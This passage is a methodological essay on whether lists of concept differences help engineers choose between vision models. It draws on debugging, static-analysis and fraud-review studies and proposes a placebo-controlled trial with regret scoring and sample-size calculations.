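Static output may be another obstacle. A third of the participants in the bird study wanted more interaction and faster switching between explanations than the program allowed. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) says explanations of vision models are still often static. The wish for explanations beyond heatmaps is not new. Balayn and colleagues say their interviews agree with those Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) conducted with practitioners in industry.

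The engineer may also be the wrong person to judge whether a difference matters. A designer who has met the wildlife-park customers may know at once that fences matter, while the engineer sees only a slightly unusual grid. Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) built *fAllureNotes*, a tool for designers who plan products around vision models. In their evaluation, it was better for assessing how a model performs in a particular context than interactive model cards, which summarize a model's performance.

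### Long lists in software engineering

None of these studies gave people hundreds of entries to read. But programmers have faced a similar task for many years, working with long, automatically generated lists of possible software faults.

Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), tested Tarantula, a technique that ranks the lines of a program by how suspicious they are, based on which lines run in failed tests and which run in successful ones. The participants were graduate students, some with years of experience in industry. In the main experiment, 24 of them looked for one fault in a Tetris game and another in NanoXML, a program that reads structured text files, with 30 minutes for each. Half had the ranked list for the first task, and the other half had it for the second.

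| Task | Average time with the list | Average time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 12 min 42 s | 14 min 14 s |
| NanoXML | 20 min 16 s | 22 min 30 s |

Neither difference was significant. The list seemed to help the ten students who solved both tasks, though. Those with the list took an average of 8 minutes 51 seconds on Tetris, and those without it took 14 minutes 28 seconds. However, Parnin and Orso chose these ten by their results, so random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups were equally skilled.

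Another ten students had the list for both tasks. For some of them, the researchers secretly moved the faulty line of Tetris down from 7th place to 35th and the faulty line of NanoXML up from 83rd to 16th. If people read such lists from the top, the first change should slow them down and the second should speed them up. Neither change had a significant effect, and the students with the improved NanoXML list were slower. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but records of the students' clicks help explain the result. More than a third of their moves skipped at least one entry, by ten places on average, and the typical student changed direction about ten times. They were searching the list for lines that fitted an idea they already had.

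Of the ten students in the main experiment who clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped using the list there. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. An engineer could likewise look at the one grid that matters and move on.

Several students gave up on the list for NanoXML because they felt it had too many false alarms, even though a reader would have to inspect less than 2% of the program to reach the faulty line, which was 83rd on the list in a program of 4,408 lines. Parnin and Orso therefore recommend reporting the position instead of the percentage. In a full ImageNet comparison, the top 1% of the 20,000 concepts would still be 200 grids, which would take an hour and 40 minutes to read at 30 seconds each.

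They also suggest combining ranking with search. Searching the NanoXML list for "colon" or "prefix" would have put the faulty line among the first five results. An engineer could search a difference list for "fence" only if its descriptions were accurate.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) covers a much larger number of warnings. It describes three failed attempts to make FindBugs, a program that looks for likely errors in code, part of Google engineers' work. In 2006, Google ran FindBugs on all its code every night and put the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but engineers hardly used the dashboard because it was outside their normal routine and mixed new problems with old ones.

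In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings.

| Outcome of the week | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on the list | 9,473 | |
| Warnings reviewed | 3,954 | 42% of all warnings |
| Bug reports filed | 1,746 | 44% of those reviewed |
| Problems fixed | 640 | 16% of those reviewed |

Many of the warnings were correct, but a large share of the bugs weren't important enough to fix. In the third attempt, warnings appeared as comments when colleagues reviewed a change to the code. Google dropped this system in 2011, partly because false alarms had made engineers lose confidence in it.

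Google now counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the engineer does nothing useful about it, even if the warning is correct. It allows no more than 10% of the warnings shown during code review to be effective false positives. Engineers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning, and the team in charge disables any checker that gets too many complaints. By January 2018, engineers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

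By this standard, a concept difference is a false alarm if it is real but irrelevant to the engineer's choice. The automatic scores for RSVC and RDX can't measure how often this happens.

The usefulness of a correct warning can also depend on its wording. One Google checker flagged calls with too many arguments, and about once a week an engineer reported that it was wrong. The checker was right each time, but the engineers had misunderstood which placeholders the function accepted. The reports stopped once the warning stated directly which ones it accepted. A label such as "animals behind fences" might similarly need an added description of what each model does with such images.

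The timing of a warning also matters. Engineers thought 74% of the problems flagged while they were building a program were real, but only 21% of those flagged in code that Google had already accepted. Google's explanation is that testing and review had already caught most of the serious problems in the accepted code. Similarly, an engineer who reads a difference list after studying the error table and the folder of disagreements may find little of importance left.

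Software warnings are an imperfect parallel for difference lists, and most of the differences suggest that the lists are harder to use. A software warning reports an error in a specific line of code. An engineer can often check the warning by reading that line, and may be able to fix the error in a minute. A concept difference doesn't identify an error, the engineer needs labelled photographs to judge it, and there may be nothing to fix. Participants in Parnin and Orso's experiment also knew about a failure when they used the ranked lists, whereas an engineer comparing A and B may not know that anything is wrong.

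On the other hand, Google's engineers had to deal with warnings one by one, while someone choosing between two models needs only one sufficiently important difference. Looking through 299 useless grids may be worthwhile if the list also contains a fault that would have driven away the company's wildlife-park customers, provided the engineer keeps reading long enough to find it. Engineers also choose between models rarely, so they might spend a whole afternoon on it, which nobody would do for every change to a program.

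### Cases in which someone acted on a finding

Reports of real use are hard to compare because they leave out different things. To grade a report, it helps to ask which decision was at stake, what people would have done without the finding, whether they confirmed the finding on new data, and whether they measured the outcome.

Many published examples address only the first question. *Shared Interest* (2022), for instance, presents a way to sort and rank large numbers of images by how well a model's heatmaps match what people consider important. This could reduce the time spent reading heatmaps, and its developers demonstrate it in several domains. But a demonstration that reveals an interesting pattern is still qualitative inspection unless someone then makes a decision based on it.

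The three cases below go further, to different degrees. The first two come from the work on AdaVision. The third is the classifier that Zeiler and Fergus improved in 2013 after looking inside an earlier network.

| Case | Decision at stake | What would have happened otherwise | Confirmed on new data? | Outcome measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining ViT-H/14 on the faults that users found | Which images to add to the training set | Ordinary images of the same objects gave a little over half the gain | Yes | Yes, as accuracy |
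| Stop signs in snow that Google's detector missed | None named | Unknown | Partly, on images chosen for resembling earlier failures | No |
| Zeiler and Fergus's improved classifier | How to design the network | Unknown, since other changes might have helped as much | Yes, on benchmark images | Yes, as accuracy |

The retraining case is the strongest because Gao and colleagues tested what would have happened otherwise. The retrained model also did better on other collections of images unlike its original training data, so it had learned more than the particular photographs users found. But this was an experiment by the tool's developers, not a deployment. AdaVision uses only a model's outputs, so its success is evidence for testing models on many images but not for showing concepts to engineers.

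Confirmation on new data matters because a model's usual test images can miss such faults. Gao and colleagues note that small test sets underestimate how badly a model does on unfamiliar images, and become less useful as its score approaches 100%. The snowy stop signs would have been stronger evidence if someone had then collected snowy and clear photographs without looking at the detector's answers, and compared the error rates. A company about to buy the detector could have used that result.

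It is unknown how much looking inside the earlier network contributed to Zeiler and Fergus's classifier. Researchers who spent the same time trying designs at random might have found one just as good. None of the three cases involved a difference list or an engineer choosing between two finished models. The expert uses that the RDX team proposes would be closer to that choice, but they are still plans.

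A well-documented case can prove that a tool's finding was useful once, but not how often this happens, because people seldom publish accounts of studying a tool's output and learning nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 teams try a tool, ten learn something useful from it and four of those write about it. Readers would see four successes and no failures, just as they would if only five teams had tried the tool and four had succeeded and published. The success rate would be 5% in the first example and 80% in the second. Companies may also keep quiet about successes to avoid admitting that a product had a fault, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

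Google's week of bug-fixing is more informative in this respect than any of the three cases, because the company also counted the warnings that did not lead to repairs. Engineers reviewed 3,314 of these, and without that number the 640 repairs would sound more impressive. A company that tries difference lists could keep a similar record. For every comparison, including those that changed nothing, it would note how many entries the engineer opened, how many led to a check on new photographs, and whether the choice of model changed.

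## How to test a list of concept differences with engineers

A company's log of model comparisons would show how often engineers acted on a difference list, but not what they would have chosen without it. Finding that out requires a comparison group, which many user studies lack. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that include a user study and found that most of the studies had serious weaknesses, such as poor reproducibility, no baseline condition or placebo explanation, and participants and tasks far removed from real use.

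A test that only compares people's satisfaction with and without an explanation is also too easy to pass. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation will leave people more satisfied than no explanation, unless it is obviously false. Yet *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review that found that much of the literature relies on questionnaires and interviews about satisfaction. Engineers would probably be more satisfied with a difference list than with no list, even if the list came from the wrong pair of models.

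### Finding out what engineers need

Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision*, argue that skipping a user study is better than running a perfunctory one. They object to studies that researchers add at the end of a project, when the results can no longer change anything. They recommend starting with needfinding, which means observing and interviewing potential users before building a tool. In one example, researchers watched how artists used paint palettes, designed a digital palette around what they saw, and then tested it with other artists. In another, the makers of a tool for designing icons learned that professionals wanted it only for trying out ideas, while novices wanted it for the finished icon.

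A researcher testing a difference list could sit with engineers during a few real choices between models. The engineers may always retrain a model before replacing it, so they need to know which photographs to collect. Or they may mostly want to know which customers will notice a change, in which case a list sorted by concept is no use to them. Bylinskii and colleagues advise against asking people whether they would use a tool, because people predict their own behaviour badly. It is better to ask an engineer to go through their last choice step by step. This work might take a week or two, and could show that the engineers make no decision that the list would improve.

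### A precedent from fraud detection

The best template for a trial with engineers is a study of fraud review in online shopping. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with three professional fraud analysts, the only ones available for the job. The analysts reviewed real past transactions that were hard for a model to classify, and could approve each one, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

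The researchers scored decisions by what they would have cost the shop. Approving a fraudulent sale counted as a loss of three times its value, and blocking a genuine one as a loss of 0.8 times its value. Each explanation listed six features of the transaction and how much each had supposedly raised or lowered the model's fraud score. Three methods produced real explanations. One placebo listed randomly chosen features, and a second listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The table shows the results for 500 transactions per condition. The times include ten minutes for every transaction passed to a senior colleague.

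| What the analysts saw | Possible revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Transaction and model's score | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Score and real explanation, three methods | 9.7%, 10.0%, 11.6% | 67 s, 66 s, 58 s |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s |

None of the real explanations reduced the losses compared with the score alone, and two of the three made the analysts significantly slower. Yet the analysts felt more confident with the real explanations, giving the highest confidence rating to between 27% and 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. They rated the placebos as poor information but decided about as well with them.

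In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, explanations appeared to improve accuracy. But half the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with only 15% of those that reach the analysts in practice, and the scoring treated all mistakes as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the mix of transactions and the scoring, along with several smaller things, and the gain disappeared. A trial of difference lists could also give misleading results if its model pairs or scoring don't match the engineers' real choices.

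In the fraud experiment, all three analysts worked through the conditions in the same order, with the placebos last. By then, they seem to have learned to ignore explanations, which may be why one real method slowed them down more than the random features did. A larger trial could avoid this flaw.

### Three groups of engineers

In a trial of difference lists, each engineer would get a written description of a deployment, such as an app that names animals for visitors to wildlife parks, with the cost of each kind of mistake. The engineer would then choose between two models for it. All participants would have the table of error rates and the folder of disagreements. Researchers would assign them at random to one of three groups:

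- the usual test results alone
- the usual results and the difference list
- the usual results and a placebo list of the same length and layout

A convincing placebo list is a real difference list for two other models, run on the same photographs. Its image grids would look as coherent as the real ones but, apart from chance matches, would contain no information about the two models being compared. A list of random features would work less well, because engineers would see at once that the images in each grid were unrelated and would ignore them. The consent form could tell everyone that some lists in the study may be uninformative. This is honest and affects both list groups equally, although it may make people trust the real list a little less than they would at work.

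Each choice might take 45 minutes. After 20 minutes with the usual results, every engineer writes down a provisional choice and how likely it is to be right. The list groups then open their lists while the others keep using the folder. At the end, everyone records a final choice, the reasons for it, and any hypotheses about how the models differ. The main result is the difference between the groups' final choices. Comparing provisional and final choices also shows how often people switched from a wrong choice to a right one, or the reverse. Writing down a choice early may make people reluctant to change it, so a pilot should include some engineers who skip this step.

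Software should record how long engineers take, because people's own estimates can be badly wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 of their own tasks and could use AI tools on about half of them, chosen at random. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that the tools had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when the tools were allowed. Engineers could similarly overestimate the time a difference list saves them.

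All groups should also be able to run both models on any photographs they like, as engineers can at work. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave online workers similar freedom with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, letting them edit a review and immediately see how the model's answer changed. For the more complex of two models, highlighting the important words in each review didn't help workers lower the model's confidence in later tests without highlights. Information about the model as a whole did help, such as a list of words that generally pushed its answer one way or the other. Like the summary in the age-guessing trial, this is mildly encouraging for difference lists, though a word is much easier to act on than a grid of images.

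Someone who doesn't know which group a hypothesis came from should then check it on new photographs, using the performance gap from Johnson's study of error groups. If a list fails, this check shows whether engineers formed wrong hypotheses or formed correct ones and still chose the wrong model.

### Deciding which choice was right

To score the choices, researchers need labelled photographs from the deployment that nobody has used for training, testing or making the list. They run both models on these photographs and add up the cost of the mistakes. The right choice is the cheaper model. The cost of a wrong choice is

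regret = cost of the chosen model's mistakes − cost of the better model's mistakes

Regret is zero for a right choice, small for a wrong choice between nearly equal models, and large when an engineer picks a model with a serious fault. A study should report regret alongside the share of right choices, because the share alone would give a good score to an engineer who gets five easy pairs right but misses one disastrous fault.

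Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the photographs. With 2,000 photographs, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points, so a true difference of two points would usually be clear. Pairs of models with smaller differences need more photographs, or should count as ties.

The mix of model pairs matters as much as the labels. On easy pairs, where the usual results already favour the right model, the list can only waste time or do harm. Suppose the list raises the share of right choices by 20 points on hard pairs and changes nothing on easy ones. If only one real choice in ten is hard, the overall gain is two points. Researchers can still use mostly hard pairs to save money, but they should tell the engineers how common faults are in the trial and adjust the final result to reflect how common hard pairs are in practice.

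### How many engineers

Suppose engineers with the usual results choose correctly half the time on hard pairs, and the trial should detect a rise to 70%. The standard calculation for comparing two proportions is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.7 and p is their average, 0.6. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The number 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is n = 93 independent decisions in each group.

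Six decisions by one engineer are not independent, because a careful engineer will tend to get more of them right. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, describe the simplest remedy, which is to calculate the number as if all decisions were independent and then multiply it by a "design effect". *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the formula:

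D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per engineer and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between engineers. With six decisions each and ρ = 0.2, D is 2. Each group then needs 186 decisions, or 31 engineers, and the whole trial needs 93.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), an experiment with health workers, reports estimates between 0.10 and 0.20 and calls them typical of such studies. The trial would need 24 engineers per group at 0.1 and 47 at 0.4, but the size of the gain affects the number needed much more.

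| Rise in right choices | Independent decisions per group | Decisions with D = 2 | Engineers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 39 | 78 | 13 |
| 50% to 70% | 93 | 186 | 31 |
| 50% to 60% | 388 | 776 | 130 |

Having each engineer make more decisions only slightly reduces the number of engineers needed. With 12 decisions each instead of six, the trial would still need 25 engineers per group, because the researchers would learn little new from extra decisions by the same person.

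Having every engineer work under all three conditions, on different pairs, would help more, because each engineer would be compared with themselves. About 38 engineers in total would then be enough, instead of 93. But someone who has seen a difference list for one pair may start looking for fences and snow in a later pair where they have no list. That would improve the baseline results and make the list look less useful. Separate groups are safer if enough engineers are available.

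The calculation covers one comparison, but a convincing result needs the list to beat both the usual results and the placebo. If the list truly improves on each by 20 points, a study with 31 engineers per group has a little under a 70% chance of detecting both gains, so a careful team would recruit more.

Once there are pilot data, researchers can replace these formulas with a simulation. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) gives an example from a study of whether people changed their minds after seeing an AI model's answer. The researchers fitted a statistical model to a pilot with 57 people, set the effects to the sizes they wanted to detect, and generated artificial results for trials of different sizes. They detected the effects in more than 80% of the simulated trials with 300 participants. A simulation for the engineers could also include differences between pairs of models,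 which the design effect above leaves out.

### Model pairs vary too

If every engineer judged the same six pairs, the result might reflect those pairs more than the tool. The list could be excellent for two models that differ on fences but useless for two that differ on blur. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* similarly argues that researchers who repeat a psychology experiment should draw a new, and often larger, sample of the test material as well as of the people.

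Suppose the list's benefit averages 20 points, with a standard deviation across model pairs of 20 points (an invented figure). With six pairs, the trial's power to show a benefit for model pairs in general would fall from 80% to below 50%, and hiring more engineers would hardly help. With 31 pairs, the power would be about 72%. Each engineer could then judge six of the 31 pairs, assigned so that each pair is judged by six engineers in each group. Arora and colleagues took a similar precaution by dividing their participants into five sets with different test reviews.

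Researchers can run any number of models on one collection of labelled photographs, so they don't need a separate collection for each of the 31 pairs. Eight models form 28 pairs. But pairs that share a model resemble each other, and testing in a single deployment doesn't show how the list performs elsewhere. Several deployments with a few models each would be a better test.

### Measuring the list itself

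The trial shows whether a list helps, but its developers also want to know which entries were worth reading. Four measures cover most of this: the share of the first k entries that new photographs confirm, the share that are both confirmed and new to the team, the share that changed a decision, and the time spent per confirmed entry.

A difference should count as confirmed if the two models' error rates on new photographs of the concept differ by more than a threshold set in advance. Before anyone opens the list, the team writes down every difference it already knows or suspects, so that it can tell which listed differences are new. Without this record, people will feel that they already knew the differences on the list.

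Suppose 20 of the 40 entries in a list are confirmed, six of those 20 are new to the team, and two of those six change a decision. Reading an entry takes 30 seconds and checking it takes 15 minutes, so reading and checking all 40 takes 620 minutes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Confirmed and new to the team | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Changed a decision | 2 of 40 | 5% |
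| Time per confirmed entry | 620 ÷ 20 | 31 minutes |
| Time per entry that changed a decision | 620 ÷ 2 | 5 hours 10 minutes |

A developer could truthfully advertise this list as 50% accurate, even though an engineer would spend more than ten hours on it to learn two useful facts. Whether they were worth the time depends on what they prevented. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that explanations are often "generated and discarded without guiding meaningful action", and only the entries that changed a decision are clear exceptions.

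The order of the entries also matters. If nine of the first ten are confirmed, an engineer who stops there spends about 17 minutes per confirmed entry instead of 31. But if the two decisive entries are in 25th and 38th place, that engineer misses both. So a test should judge the ranking by where the decisive entries are as well as by how many early entries are confirmed.

Some entries will pass the check by luck or because the threshold is easy to reach. Of the hypotheses that Johnson's students wrote about randomly chosen errors, 35% were correct. At that rate, 14 of 40 entries would be confirmed. Researchers should therefore check the placebo list in the same way. If 20 entries on the real list and 14 on the placebo list are confirmed, the real list's advantage is six entries.

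The count of changed decisions relies on engineers' own accounts of their reasons, which can be wrong. A researcher could test these accounts by giving new engineers the same list without the two decisive entries. If they choose the right model just as often, something else on the list led them to it. None of the four measures counts faults that the list missed, so some pairs should have a planted fault.

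### Tests inside a company

In a trial, researchers prepare the choices. A company can also test a difference list on its own choices, using methods that differ in cost and in what they can prove.

| Form of test | Cost | Main source of bias | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged use, with the choice written down first | A few minutes per comparison | Engineers may think less about a choice they expect to revise | How often the list changes a choice, and whether those changes turn out well |
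| List withheld until after the decision | Running the tool and checking its entries later | Hindsight | Whether the list contained warnings that the team lacked |
| Staggered introduction across teams | A year or more of coordination | Other changes over time, and teams that share what they learn | The average effect on the teams' choices, if there are many teams |
| Random assignment of releases | Half the releases go without the list | Refusals, and lessons carried over from one release to the next | The effect on that company's choices |

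All four have an advantage over medical trials because the company, after choosing B, can still run A on the photographs that users send and count the mistakes A would have made. The log can therefore show whether a change of mind was right, which most records of real use can't. It can't show how many customers would have left over A's mistakes, or whether the engineer would have made the same choice after spending another hour on the folder.

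Withholding the list works best if the person who reads it later doesn't know what went wrong. Three months after the release, a colleague from another team could read the list and write down which photographs they expect B to do badly on. Someone else then compares these predictions with B's actual mistakes. If the colleague predicted a serious fault that the team had missed, the list contained valuable information. The team might still have overlooked that entry, so the test shows only whether the list could have helped. The test is unsuitable where a fault could injure someone, because the company would be withholding a possible warning.

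In a staggered introduction, all teams eventually get the tool, in random order. Researchers compare teams that have it with teams still waiting in the same month, because models and test data improve over time, and those improvements would look like an effect of the tool in a simple before-and-after comparison. Collecting enough decisions is difficult. Twelve teams that each choose a model four times a year make 48 choices a year, so even the 186 independent decisions needed for two groups would take almost four years to collect.

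Randomly assigning releases gives the clearest result per decision but has the same shortage of decisions. It can also give misleading results when people like the tool, because they may avoid work that they have to do without it. In August 2025, METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the experiment with 16 programmers, began a larger one with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. It concluded that the missing people and tasks had made the measured benefit too small, and that the results were only very weak evidence of the real benefit's size.

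Now is a good time to run such an experiment, because difference lists are not yet so popular that engineers would refuse to work without them. A company can also reduce the problem by registering every planned release before the draw and letting nobody withdraw one afterwards. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without the tool. It notes that this last design stops people from choosing which tasks to submit, but worsens the problem of people refusing to take part and reduces statistical power.

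### Small, costly and soon out of date

Few organisations could recruit 93 engineers who choose between vision models. A team with 12 engineers per condition could still learn something if it states what effects its study could have missed. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) recommends reporting the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect a study would detect with 80% power. With 12 engineers per condition and six decisions each, this is a rise from 50% to about 81%. If such a study finds no significant difference, the list may still be very useful.

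*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that studies of how much AI helps people should not aim for statistical power at all. Its researchers put volunteers through a test protocol and concluded that describing how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful than asking the yes-or-no question of whether it helped. This is good advice for developers who want to improve a difference list. They would probably learn more from watching five engineers ignore the same grid than from a percentage. But a company deciding whether to spend ten hours on a list before each release needs a yes-or-no answer, which a description of behaviour doesn't provide.

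The trial would cost about $70,000 in engineers' pay, before the costs of labelling photographs and running the trial. This assumes that each of the 93 engineers works for five hours, including training, for a total of 465 hours at the $150 an hour that Becker and colleagues paid. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a series of studies on real-world uses that found no benefit from popular explanation methods, and calls the work important but slow. Doing the cheaper checks first can save much of this money, because there is no reason to hire the engineers if new photographs confirm no more entries from the real list than from the placebo list.

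A result can also go out of date quickly. By early 2026, METR thought it likely that AI tools were speeding programmers up more than they had a year earlier. Researchers can't prevent this, but they can make the trial easy to repeat by freezing the version of the tool, publishing the protocol, and keeping the deployments and labelled photographs for testing later versions. They would still need new participants and some new model pairs. Once researchers have checked simulated participants against engineers, the simulations could help them choose which versions to test again.

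### Results that would count against the tool

Before the trial, researchers should write down which results would count as failure. The clearest failure would be if engineers given the list chose no better than those given the usual results. With 31 engineers per group, the margin of error is about 14 points, so a measured difference of zero would rule out the 20-point gain the trial was designed to detect, but not a gain of ten points.

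If engineers do better with the list than with the usual results, but no better than with the placebo, the benefit probably came from looking at photographs for longer or in a more organised way. A company could get this benefit without comparing the models' concepts, for example by sorting the folder of disagreements into groups of similar images. If engineers become more confident without making the right choice more often, that should count as harm, because confident engineers are less likely to run another test before the release.

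Even a list that passes all these comparisons could be a poor use of time. In the example above, reading and checking 40 entries took 620 minutes. If labelling a photograph takes 20 seconds, an engineer could spend that time labelling 1,860 photographs from the deployment and counting which model makes the more serious mistakes. That would often be enough to choose between the models when the faults are common. The list is more likely to help with rare faults. A fault that affects one photograph in 1,000 would appear about twice in those 1,860, too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern, whereas a single grid could show it nine times. Adding a fourth group that gets extra labelled photographs instead of a list would show how often this advantage is real.
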